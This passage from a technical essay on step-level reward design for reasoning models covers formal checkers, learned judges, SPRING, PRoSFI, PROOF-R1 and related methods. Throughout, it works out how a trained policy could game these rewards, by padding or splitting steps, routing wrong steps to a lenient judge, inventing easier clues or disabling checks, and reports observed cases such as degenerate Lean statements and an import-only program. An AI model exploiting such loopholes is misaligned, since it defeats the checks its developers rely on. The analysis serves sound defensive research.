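Scoring a chain by its minimum step score deals with padding best, but in a hybrid score it increases the gain from avoiding the checker. With an average, at the rates assumed earlier, moving five correct steps from the checker to the judge raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.95. With a minimum, the chain scores 1 only if all five steps pass. If the verdicts are independent, that happens 33% of the time with the checker (0.80⁵) and 77% with the judge (0.95⁵), so the gain rises from 0.15 to about 0.45. Merging the five steps into one would also help, because if the checker passes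 the merged step 80% of the time, the expected score rises from 0.33 to 0.80. Requiring a formal proof of every step would prevent the model from moving steps to the judge, but the incentive to merge them would remain.

Designers can also reward progress instead of steps. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this for a single AIME problem in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. A prompted judge checked each solution for five known milestones, and later milestones earned exponentially larger rewards. The policy's accuracy on the problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer earned a reward.

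A trivial step earns nothing under such a scheme unless the judge misclassifies it as a milestone, but the experiment didn't test padding. Partial credit can also rise without the model solving the problem. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its average reward climbed to about 0.6 while its accuracy stayed at zero. The milestones came from a known solution, so a scorer for problems without one would need some other way to determine whether a checked step adds information.

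## Rewarding a checked step only when it adds information

A checker that tests only for truth gives "0.8P = 0.8P" the same score as a real deduction. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPRING, a training method for logic puzzles whose reward separates the two. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether each formal step is true and whether it adds anything to the steps before it. This novelty test could become the formal half of a hybrid score, though SPRING itself has no learned judge.

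### When a true step counts as new

Take a puzzle in which Ana, Ben and Cleo live in a row of houses numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, one person to a house. There are three clues:

1. Ana doesn't live in house 1.
2. Ana doesn't live in house 3.
3. Ben lives somewhere to the left of Cleo.

Only one arrangement fits: Ben, Ana, Cleo.

SPRING keeps the rules of the puzzle (D, here one person to a house) separate from the clues (C). P stands for the formal steps already accepted, leaving out contradictory ones, and z for the new step. The solver then applies these definitions:

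- z is **valid** if it follows from the rules and clues: D ∪ C ∪ {z} has a solution and D ∪ C ∪ {not z} has none.
- z is **tautological** if it follows from the rules alone: D ∪ {not z} has no solution.
- z is **novel** if it is valid, isn't equivalent to any clue, and could still be true or false given the earlier steps: D ∪ P ∪ {z} and D ∪ P ∪ {not z} both have solutions.
- z is **contradictory** if D ∪ C ∪ P ∪ {z} has no solution.
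- The formal steps Z are **consistent with the final solution** F if D ∪ Z ∪ {F} has a solution.

The table applies them to a chain for the three-house puzzle.

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives in house 1, 2 or 3 | Tautological | The rules already require it |
| Ana doesn't live in house 1 | Valid, not novel | It repeats clue 1 |
| Ana lives in house 2 | Novel | It also needs clue 2 |
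| Ben doesn't live in house 2 | Valid, not novel | Ana already lives there |
| Cleo lives in house 1 | Contradictory | Ben couldn't live to Cleo's left |
| Ben lives in house 1 | Novel | It needs clue 3 |

If the chain ends with the correct arrangement, the contradictory step also makes the otherwise consistent chain inconsistent with its own solution.

The novelty test leaves out the clues because they imply every valid step, so nothing would count as new if the solver could use them. If a conclusion is already contained in the premises, it's hard to say what anyone learns by deducing it. *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (2014) recounts that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named this problem the "scandal of deduction." SPRING avoids it by comparing each step with what the chain has established so far.

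This has the odd effect that a policy can gain by not restating its premises before drawing a conclusion. If the chain had repeated clue 2 as well as clue 1, "Ana lives in house 2" would have followed from the repeated clues and the rules, and would have earned nothing. Arguments by supposition are also a problem. If A turns out to be a liar, a solver would mark the formal step "A is a knight" as contradictory, even if the policy assumed it only to refute it. The policy would have to write "if A is a knight, then B is a liar" instead.

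### The reward and its results

The full reward R has a base part B and a process part S:

B = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

S = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

R = B + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × S, if the translated clues can all hold together

R = B, if they can't

"Parsed" is 1 if a program can read the output as formal statements, and "format" is 1 if prose and formal steps alternate as instructed. The process part gets full weight when the answer is right and half weight when it is wrong. The solver works from the policy's own translation of the clues.

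Ali and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and tested them on three benchmarks. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles like the one above, most of them much larger. AR-LSAT contains analytical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test. In Knights and Knaves, every character either always tells the truth or always lies. The table gives the percentage of 700 ZebraLogic puzzles that each model solved completely. "Answers only" is the better of two runs trained without the process part.

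| Model | Answers only | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

SPRING also beat the answer-only runs by 5 to 11 points on AR-LSAT and by 8 to 16 points on Knights and Knaves. Removing the novelty term lowered accuracy for every model on every benchmark. On ZebraLogic, three of the four models did worse with the remaining solver signals than with no process reward.

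Chains were also shorter with novelty rewards. When the 4-billion-parameter model solved a ZebraLogic puzzle, it took 22 steps on average with SPRING and 35 without the novelty term. The model solved more puzzles with SPRING, so the chains probably weren't shorter because the solved puzzles were easier. In failed attempts, the average fell from 49 steps without the novelty term to 9 with SPRING, and contradictions fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per 100 steps.

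None of this directly shows that the novelty test prevents padding. The version without the novelty test rewarded consistency and penalized contradictions, but it didn't reward valid steps, so adding trivial ones would have done little to raise the score. A fairer experiment would compare SPRING with a reward for every valid step.

### Splitting one deduction into several

A policy could still earn more by splitting a deduction into smaller steps. The three-house puzzle has six possible arrangements before the clues rule any out. The chain above reaches the solution in two novel steps, and a single formal step giving all three positions would count as one. But the policy could rule out the five wrong arrangements one at a time. "Ana isn't in house 1 or Ben isn't in house 2" excludes only the order Ana, Ben, Cleo. Four similar statements exclude the other wrong arrangements, and all five statements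 pass the novelty test.

The policy can even get credit for a repeated clue by splitting it into fragments. Repeating the clue "Ana doesn't live in house 1" earns nothing, but the policy can divide it into two statements that each exclude one arrangement, and both count as new. Joining two clues with "and" also counts as new, because the result isn't equivalent to either clue.

Each novel step must exclude at least one remaining arrangement, so the number of novel steps can't exceed the number of wrong arrangements. This limit matters with three houses, but a puzzle with five houses and five attributes has 120⁵, or about 25 billion, arrangements, so in practice a response would reach its length cap first.

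Ali and colleagues don't specify whether the novelty term counts novel steps or measures their share of all steps. A count would reward every fragment of a novel step that the model splits up. With a share, a chain of two novel and two redundant steps scores 0.50, and splitting the two novel steps into five novel fragments raises that to 5/7, or 0.71. Splitting doesn't raise the share if all the steps are already novel.

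The trained models showed no sign of doing this. Their solved chains had about 11 formal steps and averaged between 2.1 and 4.9 novel steps across the four difficulty levels. But the researchers trained on only 250 ZebraLogic puzzles and stopped each run when validation performance no longer improved, which limited the chance for a policy to learn this behavior.

A better measure would pay for how much a step narrows the possibilities. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026), which builds puzzles about dates, measures the information in a clue this way:

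information = log₂(possibilities before) − log₂(possibilities after)

When the measure is applied to successive steps, "Ana lives in house 2" cuts six arrangements to two and earns 1.58 bits, and "Ben lives in house 1" earns the last 1 bit. The five fragments earn 0.26, 0.32, 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bits. Both routes total 2.58 bits, so splitting the steps doesn't raise the score. However, the solver has to count the remaining arrangements, which is usually much harder than finding one. The measure would also need a way to withhold credit for clues restated in pieces.

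*SHAPE* (2026) uses the same principle without a formal solver. It estimates how promising the reasoning is after each segment and rewards the change in that estimate, so intermediate gains and losses cancel out. It also reduces the reward for long segments, which discourages extra words.

### Steps without a formal part, and clues that can't all hold

SPRING's definition of a step makes the formal part optional. A claim made only in prose earns no novelty credit but can't incur the contradiction penalty. A policy therefore gains by formalizing deductions it is likely to get right, and is slightly safer leaving doubtful ones in prose. This incentive is much weaker than the route premium in a hybrid score, because no judge rewards the prose.

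Taken literally, the consistency definition also gives the full consistency score to a chain with no formal steps, because an empty set of steps can't conflict with a solution that obeys the rules. Such a chain would lose the format reward and all novelty credit, so omitting formal steps is a poor strategy for a policy that can solve the puzzle.

Adding a judge would let a policy earn reward for padding by writing it in prose. The solver gives no reward for a correct but redundant step, whereas the judge assumed earlier passes 95% of correct steps. To prevent such padding, the designer would have to make the judge's score depend on novelty too.

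The policy can also switch off the step checks by translating the clues so that they contradict one another, which loses the process reward but keeps the accuracy reward. Ali and colleagues report no policy that did this deliberately, and the analysis below is based on the published weights.

Switching off the checks pays exactly when S is negative:

0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency < 0.15 × contradiction

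If each term lies between 0 and 1, this never happens when the steps are consistent with the final solution. When they aren't, it happens if the novelty term is less than 0.375 times the contradiction term. The policy can gain at most 0.15 with a correct answer or 0.075 with a wrong one. A clean chain can earn 0.70 or 0.35 from the same checks, so a capable policy has little reason to break them. But if the contradiction term is an uncapped count, three contradictions outweigh a full consistency score when the novelty term is zero.

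A policy that can't solve a puzzle could get a higher reward by writing down a different, solvable set of clues and reasoning correctly from those. A readable, well-formatted wrong answer scores 0.25 without the process part and up to 0.60 with it. A correct answer in the same format would still score higher, at 0.85, even with S at zero. The invented clues would matter mainly when all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong.

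The trainer could prevent most of this by checking that the known solution satisfies the policy's version of the clues. ZebraLogic puzzles are also originally written as formal constraints, so the trainer could give those to the solver directly. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) discards a translation when the solver finds no answer or several, but it does this when answering questions, not in training. Its test would catch contradictory clues but not an invented set of clues with a unique answer.

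### Statements that pass because they are empty

In Lean, a statement can be empty without being a tautology. The earlier theorem about 3^x = 5 is an example, because its premise was impossible. Human-written formal statements have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found 398 machine-confirmed problems in five Lean benchmarks and their variants, including theorems that hold vacuously.

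Policies can soon learn to produce empty statements. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to translate whole mathematical problems into Lean. When only valid syntax was rewarded, the model soon wrote the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Adding a language model that compared the translation with the original prevented this. In the main experiment, which used both checks, accuracy on the ProofNet benchmark rose from 4% to 26%.

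*SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for computer programs, gives zero reward to empty conditions such as "ensures true". Without that rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. For the same reason, a reasoning model can learn to prefer trivial steps that pass the check over a difficult deduction that might fail. But a list of forbidden forms covers only the empty statements its designers anticipated.

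*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a more general test, which replaces the conclusion of a finished Lean proof with an arbitrary new one. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. This test should expose the 3^x = 5 proof. Mei and Douglas also check whether one of Lean's simplest proof methods is enough, which would catch "0.8P = 0.8P".

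In one case, their test found an error that every language model judge had missed. The original text listed the zeros of a function in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by their real parts. No list of all the zeros could follow that order, so the theorem was provable but vacuous.

Mei and Douglas also substitute numbers into a statement where possible, which would expose a false equation such as 1.2 × 0.8P = P. On a set of graduate-level problems, this check flagged 41 statements that the dataset had labelled correct, and experts found defects in all of them. Many of these errors were already in the original problems, and a faithful translation preserves them.

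The vacuity check was less reliable. It flagged 39 statements across three external datasets, and 21 were false alarms. Two of these datasets had no finished proofs, so for those the researchers could test only whether a statement had a very simple proof. Useful steps are often easy to prove, so a simple proof doesn't always mean the statement is empty.

Combining these checks with language model judges left fewer errors among the accepted statements, but it also flagged 15% to 45% of correct statements on three labelled datasets. Those rates are for whole theorems, and nobody used the checks as a training reward. If a similar filter removed 15% of the correct steps that the checker would otherwise pass, the pass rate of 0.80 assumed earlier would fall to 0.68. The gain from sending a correct step to the judge would then rise from 0.15 to 0.27, so guarding against empty statements can give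 a model more reason to avoid the checker.

### Counting only what the answer uses

A step can also be true and new but irrelevant to the answer. In access-control experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, one verifier checked whether the reasons a policy cited were enough to determine the decision, but it couldn't detect unnecessary ones. The policy learned to cite about eight of the ten available features, even where three would do. Its reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward, which also deducted for irrelevant reasons, raised the true score to 0.87. The experiments used lists of reasons rather than steps of an argument.

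For steps, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, trace credit backwards from the answer. Their method, RECAP, asks a language model which earlier steps each step relies on, and whether the earlier step is necessary support, helpful context or mere repetition. The final answer starts with a credit of 1. Each step divides its credit among the steps it relies on:

credit of step i = sum over later steps j of (w_ij / W_j) × credit of step j

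Here w_ij is the weight of the link from i to j, and W_j is the total weight of all links into j. Suppose links for necessary support have weight 1, links for context have weight 0.5, and the answer to the shop-price problem has 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P as necessary support. If the labelling model marks the padding step "0.8P = 0.8P" as context, the useful step gets 2/3 of the credit and the padding gets 1/3. If it marks the padding as repetition, the padding gets no credit.

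Because the credit is divided, a step can't create more of it by claiming extra dependencies. RECAP combines this credit with a measure of whether each step makes the known answer more likely, then rescales the result within each chain. Padding can therefore change which tokens GRPO reinforces most, but it doesn't raise the reward for the chain as a whole.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RECAP raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points on four mathematics benchmarks and shortened answers by 8% to 31%. Three labelling models classified 5% to 6% of RECAP's steps as not contributing to the answer, compared with 20% to 25% of GRPO's. Randomly shuffling the dependency credits produced equally short answers but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so the labels did more than shorten answers.

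Some of the apparent reduction in useless steps may come from merging steps. The average number of steps fell from 9.3 to 4.3 while total length fell much less, so the remaining steps were longer. A useless remark inside a useful step no longer counts as a dead end. But RECAP also wrote fewer equations as training went on, which merging alone wouldn't explain.

The dependency labels come from a learned judge, which a policy might learn to mislead. PRoSFI instead has the policy list each step's dependencies, but those lists need their own check. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a more direct test, InT, which changes a step and observes whether the outcome changes. But a language model may reach the right answer despite a damaged step, or fail because the change disrupted its reasoning.

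In a closed puzzle, a solver can make the test exact by removing steps as long as the rest still determine the solution. In the three-house puzzle, "Ana lives in house 2" and "Ben lives in house 1" would remain. However, a chain made of the five fragments would keep all five, so the test removes irrelevant steps but doesn't stop a policy from splitting useful ones.

### Why these tests are hard to run outside closed puzzles

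Steps are unusually easy to check in a puzzle with one solution because every statement either follows from the puzzle's constraints or contradicts them. A solver can also show that a step is new by finding an arrangement that fits all the earlier steps but not this one. In most of mathematics, however, failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. A checker that treated every failure as evidence of novelty would give more credit when its prover was weaker, and a policy could earn reward by restating old facts in forms the prover can't derive from the earlier steps.

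Ordinary problems also lack a clear boundary between rules and clues. In the shop-price problem, 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P follows from arithmetic alone. If arithmetic is part of the rules, the step that solves the problem is as tautological as "0.8P = 0.8P". If it isn't, someone has to decide which arithmetic facts the solver can assume, and a slightly different choice would change which steps earn credit.

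D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) offer another way to think about information in a deduction. Some conclusions follow directly from what is known, while others require temporary assumptions, and the more deeply those assumptions are nested, the more computation the conclusion takes. A reward could give more credit for conclusions that require temporary assumptions. But their theory covers Boolean logic, and difficulty is an imperfect guide to usefulness. The calculation that settles the shop-price problem is easy, and a policy could prove difficult theorems that have nothing to do with the price.

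## Requiring or rewarding formal statements

SPRING lets a policy choose which steps to write formally, but PRoSFI, the training method in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, requires the policy to list its steps as formal conclusions. No learned judge scores what the policy leaves in prose, so vague wording earns no extra reward. Other methods reward formal work but don't require it.

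### A formal conclusion for every step

Under PRoSFI, the policy first reasons in ordinary prose, then writes a summary in which each step has an identifier, the premises and earlier steps it depends on, the rule of inference it uses, and a conclusion written as a logical formula. A step can depend on at most four items, and the last conclusion must match one of the answer options. A formal tool such as Z3 then checks whether each conclusion follows from the items its step depends on.

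Formal statements let the solver block some mistakes that are easy to miss in prose. For example, a model trained only on final answers inferred "Miracle is selfless" from "Miracle is not self-centered". Many readers would accept that step, but the two properties are unrelated as formulas, so the solver would reject it unless a premise connected them.

The whole response gets a single reward:

- 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step is verified
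- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step is not verified
- 0.1 if only the format is correct
- 0 otherwise

As with minimum scoring, padding can't raise this reward, but merging steps can. If the answer is right and each step independently has a 95% chance of passing, the average reward is 0.84 for a five-step summary and 0.55 for a twenty-step one. Only the limit on dependencies stops the policy from putting a long argument into one step.

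The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles in which every premise comes with its formula. They compared PRoSFI with a reward for final answers and with a version in which the policy had to write complete Lean proofs. In the table, "Sound" means the answer was correct and GPT-OSS-120B judged the reasoning valid. The Extra problems are harder than any in the training set. All figures are percentages of responses.

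| Training | Problems | Correct answer | Sound | Correct but not sound | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Hard | 91.3 | 22.0 | 69.3 | – |
| Complete Lean proofs | Hard | 92.3 | 33.1 | 59.2 | 13.8 |
| PRoSFI | Hard | 93.0 | 76.1 | 16.9 | not given |
| Answers only | Extra | 87.0 | 11.9 | 75.1 | – |
| Complete Lean proofs | Extra | 83.2 | 10.5 | 72.7 | 4.4 |
| PRoSFI | Extra | 91.9 | 56.1 | 35.8 | not given |

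PRoSFI made the reasoning much sounder without lowering accuracy. On Knights and Knaves puzzles with eight characters, it raised soundness from 47.9% to 80.9%.

Demanding complete proofs worked badly. Few of the Lean scripts compiled, and those that did usually consisted of one general-purpose command. On both sets of problems, far fewer responses earned the full reward than were sound, so at least 58% of the sound ones missed it. The paper reports that this version lowered both accuracy and soundness, but in its figures both fell only on the Extra problems. PRoSFI requires the policy to state only the conclusions, which a small model can manage, and leaves the proving to the solver.

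### What the formal steps leave out

The researchers warn that a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the formulas may not cover the whole argument. The solver checks only the summary. In the shop-price problem, a policy could write "equal percentages balance out" in its prose, put 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P in the summary, and still receive the full reward of 1.0.

A response needs a correct answer to earn the full reward, so the table implies that at most 16.9% of responses on the Hard problems and 35.8% on the Extra ones earned it with unsound reasoning. The true shares are probably lower, since some of those responses will have failed the solver's check. Compared with training on answers alone, PRoSFI reduced the share of correct but unsound responses by about three quarters on the Hard problems and by half on the Extra ones.

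These figures also depend on the judge. When the researchers read ten PRoSFI responses themselves, they found invalid deductions in five and no errors in three. In the other two, the judge had flagged minor faults (an unnecessary premise and a misnamed rule), so it may be slightly too strict. But the same model accepted 38% of the wrong steps in Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, so it may also miss errors here.

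The gap matters mainly to people who read the prose to see how the model reasoned, because only the argument in the summary is checked. GRPO also reinforces the whole response, so a full reward makes the prose more likely too, even when it disagrees with the summary.

### Scoring formal steps one at a time

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same format but scores each step separately. In its method, PROOF-R1, a badly formed step gets 0, and a well-formed step that doesn't follow from its dependencies gets 0.1. A step that follows but misapplies its stated rule, or makes no progress, gets 0.3. A step that passes every check gets 1. Repeated conclusions, restated premises and tautologies count as making no progress.

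The method then subtracts a running average of the scores for steps that use the same rule, keeping that average between 0.3 and 0.7. A trivial step therefore scores between −0.4 and 0, and a good step scores between +0.3 and +0.7, so the policy can't gain reward by writing trivial steps such as "0.8P = 0.8P".

A model could still raise its score with a true, new deduction that is irrelevant to the answer. PROOF-R1 gives credit for a correct answer only to the steps that the answer depends on, but an irrelevant step keeps its own positive score. The trained 7-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploiting this. Its responses averaged 355 tokens, almost the same as before training.

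The researchers also wrote their own version of PRoSFI because its code wasn't public. The table shows the percentage of formal steps on ProverQA that followed from their dependencies.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 68.1 | 94.2 |
| PRoSFI, rebuilt | 62.6 | 95.1 |
| PROOF-R1 | 70.2 | 96.6 |

With the weaker model, PRoSFI did worse than both training on answers alone and no task-specific training (67.6%). This was not a close replication, since the rebuilt version trained only a small set of added weights and answered 38.6% of hard problems correctly, compared with 93.0% in the original. Still, the result fits a weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. If 62.6% of steps are valid and errors are independent, only about 10% of five-step chains are valid throughout, so the policy seldom receives the full reward.

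When the policy writes the formulas, the checker itself makes very few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reran the checks with a second solver, cvc5, and it agreed with Z3 on all 30,934 steps for which both reached a verdict. The assumption that the checker rejects a fifth of correct steps is too pessimistic for this setting. But ProverQA also supplies the premises as formulas, so neither method has to translate the problem.

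### Bonuses for formal steps

A designer could instead keep the judge and add a bonus for every step that the formal checker proves. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each proved step earns 0.05. Twenty statements such as 1 + 1 = 2 then earn as much as a correct answer, and a policy can keep adding them until it reaches the length limit. Rewarding at most five steps limits the bonus to 0.25, but the policy can still earn all of it with trivial statements.

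A bonus for proved steps also does little to prevent evasion. A wrong step that the checker would reject can't earn the bonus, so the policy still scores higher by leaving that step to the judge.

Cao and colleagues avoid the padding problem by not rewarding formal steps, although their paper's title mentions a "bonus". Their policy can call a formal tool as it reasons. A correct, well-formed response receives about 4 points and a wrong one −2, whether or not the policy used the tool.

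Their formula subtracts half a point for every call after the third. The published pseudocode is much harsher, treating a fourth call as a format violation worth −6 and a seventh as a fatal error worth −8. Under those rules, a policy that needs four checks would score higher by guessing the answer after three. The average number of calls fell from 2.3 to 1.9 in the first 40 of 120 training updates. The researchers regard this as greater efficiency, but the penalties could also explain it.

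The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same problems without formal checks. Most of that advantage came from imitating worked examples, because the averages were already 49.8% and 36.3% before any reinforcement learning.

An earlier version required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every part of the reasoning, which made the model worse at mathematics. The model would use Z3 to confirm a sum instead of adding two numbers. One task was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. The model proposed 81, which isn't a cube, and wrote a confused check that printed "DISPROVED". It then wrote that a closer look had confirmed 81. Mathematics scores improved substantially after the researchers dropped the requirement.

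Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, do pay for formal work. Their policy solves yes-or-no logic puzzles by writing programs for solvers such as Z3, and its reward has four parts:

- 0.1 for an answer in the right format
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer
- 0.1 if the last program runs and uses the assigned solver
- 1 if the formula in that program is equivalent to a reference formula

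Z3 tests equivalence by looking for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. The reference is available because each puzzle began as a formula, which a language model then put into words.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 97.2% of the test puzzles, and 94.0% of its formulas matched the reference. When the researchers removed the reward for equivalence, accuracy fell to 91.2% and the share of matching formulas to 80.6%. The model sometimes submitted a program that only imported Z3 and printed a message saying so. The program did no reasoning, but it ran, and the one-off reward of 0.1 for running was enough to encourage such submissions even though it was only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

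Only the last program counts, so writing more programs doesn't raise the reward. A reference formula would also stop a policy from inventing an easier set of clues, which is a loophole in SPRING. But the formula covers only the problem statement, not the solution steps. A chain of reasoning can continue in many valid ways, so no single formula can serve as the reference for its next step.

### Writing only in Lean

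The judge is unnecessary if the policy writes only formal proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* gives the policy a theorem already stated in Lean and scores each tactic (a command that carries out part of a proof). If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. Otherwise, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

The method subtracts the group's success rate from these scores. If a quarter of the proofs in a group succeed, each tactic in a successful proof gets +0.75. Tactics in failed proofs get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from that error on. The method applies the result only to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the command, and combines it with the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole proof.

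A policy therefore can't make up for a failed proof by adding correct but useless lines. In a successful proof, however, a useless tactic gets the same +0.75 as one the proof needs. Average proof length still stayed stable during training. A time limit may discourage padding, because a proof earns nothing if Lean can't check it within 15 seconds. The researchers found that limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, and suggest that shorter limits favour concise proofs.

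The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on the competition problems in MiniF2F, about twice the gain from rewarding whole proofs alone. On ProofNet, which has undergraduate mathematics problems, its score fell slightly, from 19.1% to 19.0%.

Lean-only training can cover any theorem stated in Lean, which in 2026 includes a lot of advanced mathematics, but it leaves out the work of turning a problem into a theorem. In the shop-price problem, someone has to recognize that the second 20% applies to the reduced price before starting a proof about 1.2 × 0.8P. The policy also gets no practice in explaining its reasoning, and the researchers leave open how to score long explanations this way.

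### When correct reasoning can't be formalized

Most reasoning isn't written in Lean, so a designer who wants to stop models from exploiting the learned judge has to decide how to score steps that the translator can't handle. *LogicTrack* gives these steps no credit, even when they are correct.

With GRPO, the harm arises mainly when some solutions to a question are easier to formalize than others. If no solution to a geometry problem can be formalized, every chain in the group gets the same zero for its steps, so the step score provides no training signal. But suppose one solution to a counting problem pairs up the members of two sets, while another uses a long calculation that Lean can check. The calculation gets the higher score even if the pairing argument is correct and easier to understand. Over many such questions, the policy would drift towards methods that are easy to formalize.

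The policy may also stop including explanations. For example, a chain might contain four proved steps and the remark "it helps to treat each percentage change as a multiplication". If the remark counts as a step that scores 0, the chain averages 0.8, and deleting the remark raises the average to 1.

The designer could leave unformalized steps out of the average instead, but then some errors would also go unpenalized. A solution with four proved steps and one wrong step would average 0.8 if the checker rejects the wrong step, but 1 if that step is too vague for the translator to formalize. PRoSFI avoids this problem by keeping prose out of the scored summary, so explanations don't lower the score, but they aren't checked either.

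The drawback is greatest when a single missing proof loses the full reward. The table shows how often a fully correct chain would earn that reward if each step independently had the same chance of being translated and proved.

| Chance for each correct step | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

One could reply that this drawback will shrink as autoformalization improves. The table supports this, since going from 90% to 99% makes a large difference to long chains. The choice of translator already matters. Cao and colleagues had three models turn 103 chains of reasoning into prose with formal checks, and discarded a chain when the checks too often failed to give the expected output. They discarded 45.6% of the chains from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 22.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Formal checks also have some use outside mathematics.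 On a benchmark of questions about US tax law, their trained model scored 64.7%, while the best of the other models they tested scored 61.0%.

The reply works best for claims with a clear formal meaning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions that are ambiguous or rely on common sense can lead to faulty translations and therefore wrong feedback.

A correct step may not get credit even if it is translated perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues tested PROOF-R1 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, some valid steps used inference rules that the checker lacked. The researchers had to add seven families of rules before the checker could accept those steps. In training, the original checker would have given such a step 0.3, the same score as a tautology.

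For steps that remain out of reach, a designer could bring back a judge trained on Lean's verdicts, like the one Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built. When a proof contains an error, they reward the judge's step labels with a product:

share of correct steps passed × share of wrong steps caught

A judge that passes everything or rejects everything gets 0. The judge assumed earlier, which passes 95% of correct steps and 35% of wrong ones, would get 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62. This training discourages the judge from passing everything, but the route premium remains for any wrong steps it still passes.

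## Setting payments so that neither route earns more

A designer who keeps both checks can try to adjust the reward for each verdict so that neither route earns more. A hybrid score is neutral if the average reward for a correct step is the same under either check, and likewise for a wrong step. The policy then gains nothing, on average, by wording a step to avoid the formal checker.

The examples below assume, as before, that the checker passes 80% of correct steps and no wrong ones, and that the judge passes 95% of correct steps and 35% of wrong ones.

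### Two payments for the judge

The simplest fix is to give a smaller reward for the judge's approval. If a pass from the checker earns 1 and a pass from the judge earns 0.80/0.95 = 0.842, a correct step earns 0.80 on average by either route. But a wrong step still earns an average of 0.35 × 0.842 = 0.295 from the judge and nothing from the checker. Reducing the judge's reward further would shrink that gain, but only a reward of zero would remove it.

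The designer also needs a penalty for failing. Let a pass from the judge pay u and a fail pay v. Neutrality requires

0.95u + 0.05v = 0.80 (correct steps)

0.35u + 0.65v = 0 (wrong steps)

The solution is u = 0.867 and v = −0.467. With these payments, a policy that gets 70% of its steps right averages 0.56 on either route. Under the original payments, it averaged 0.77 by sending every step to the judge.

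With the earlier symbols (a and e for the checker's pass rates on correct and wrong steps, b and d for the judge's), the general solution is

u − v = (a − e) / (b − d)

v = (be − ad) / (b − d)

The worse the judge is at telling correct steps from wrong ones, the further apart the rewards for a pass and a fail have to be. At the rates Pandit and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on olympiad solutions, a pass would earn 0.87 and a fail would lose 0.23. For the 72-billion-parameter PRM in the same test, a pass would earn 1.47 and a fail would lose 5.20. One in ten correct steps would incur that penalty, making the training signal very noisy.

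Payments that are neutral on average can also leave the policy room to gain on particular kinds of step. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong algebra steps and 60% of wrong geometry steps, and the policy makes equally many of each. The average is 35%, so the payments above appear neutral. But a wrong geometry step earns 0.33 from the judge, while a wrong algebra step loses 0.33, so the policy can still gain by sending its geometry mistakes to the judge. The same problem affects correct steps. A correct step that the prover can prove only 40% of the time earns 0.40 from the checker and 0.80 from the judge.

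### Learning from a verifier with known error rates

The payments u and v are a rescaled version of a known correction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace a verdict R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − false-acceptance rate) / (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

On average, this gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For the assumed judge, a pass becomes 1.083 and a fail becomes −0.583. Multiplying both by 0.80, the checker's pass rate for correct steps, gives u and v.

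Cai and colleagues describe a version of the correction for step scores, but their training experiments scored final answers. In one experiment, they set the false rejection rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 17.6% after training on the faulty rewards and 31.2% with the correction. The corrected training also scaled rewards differently from ordinary GRPO, so correcting for the error rates may not explain the whole gain.

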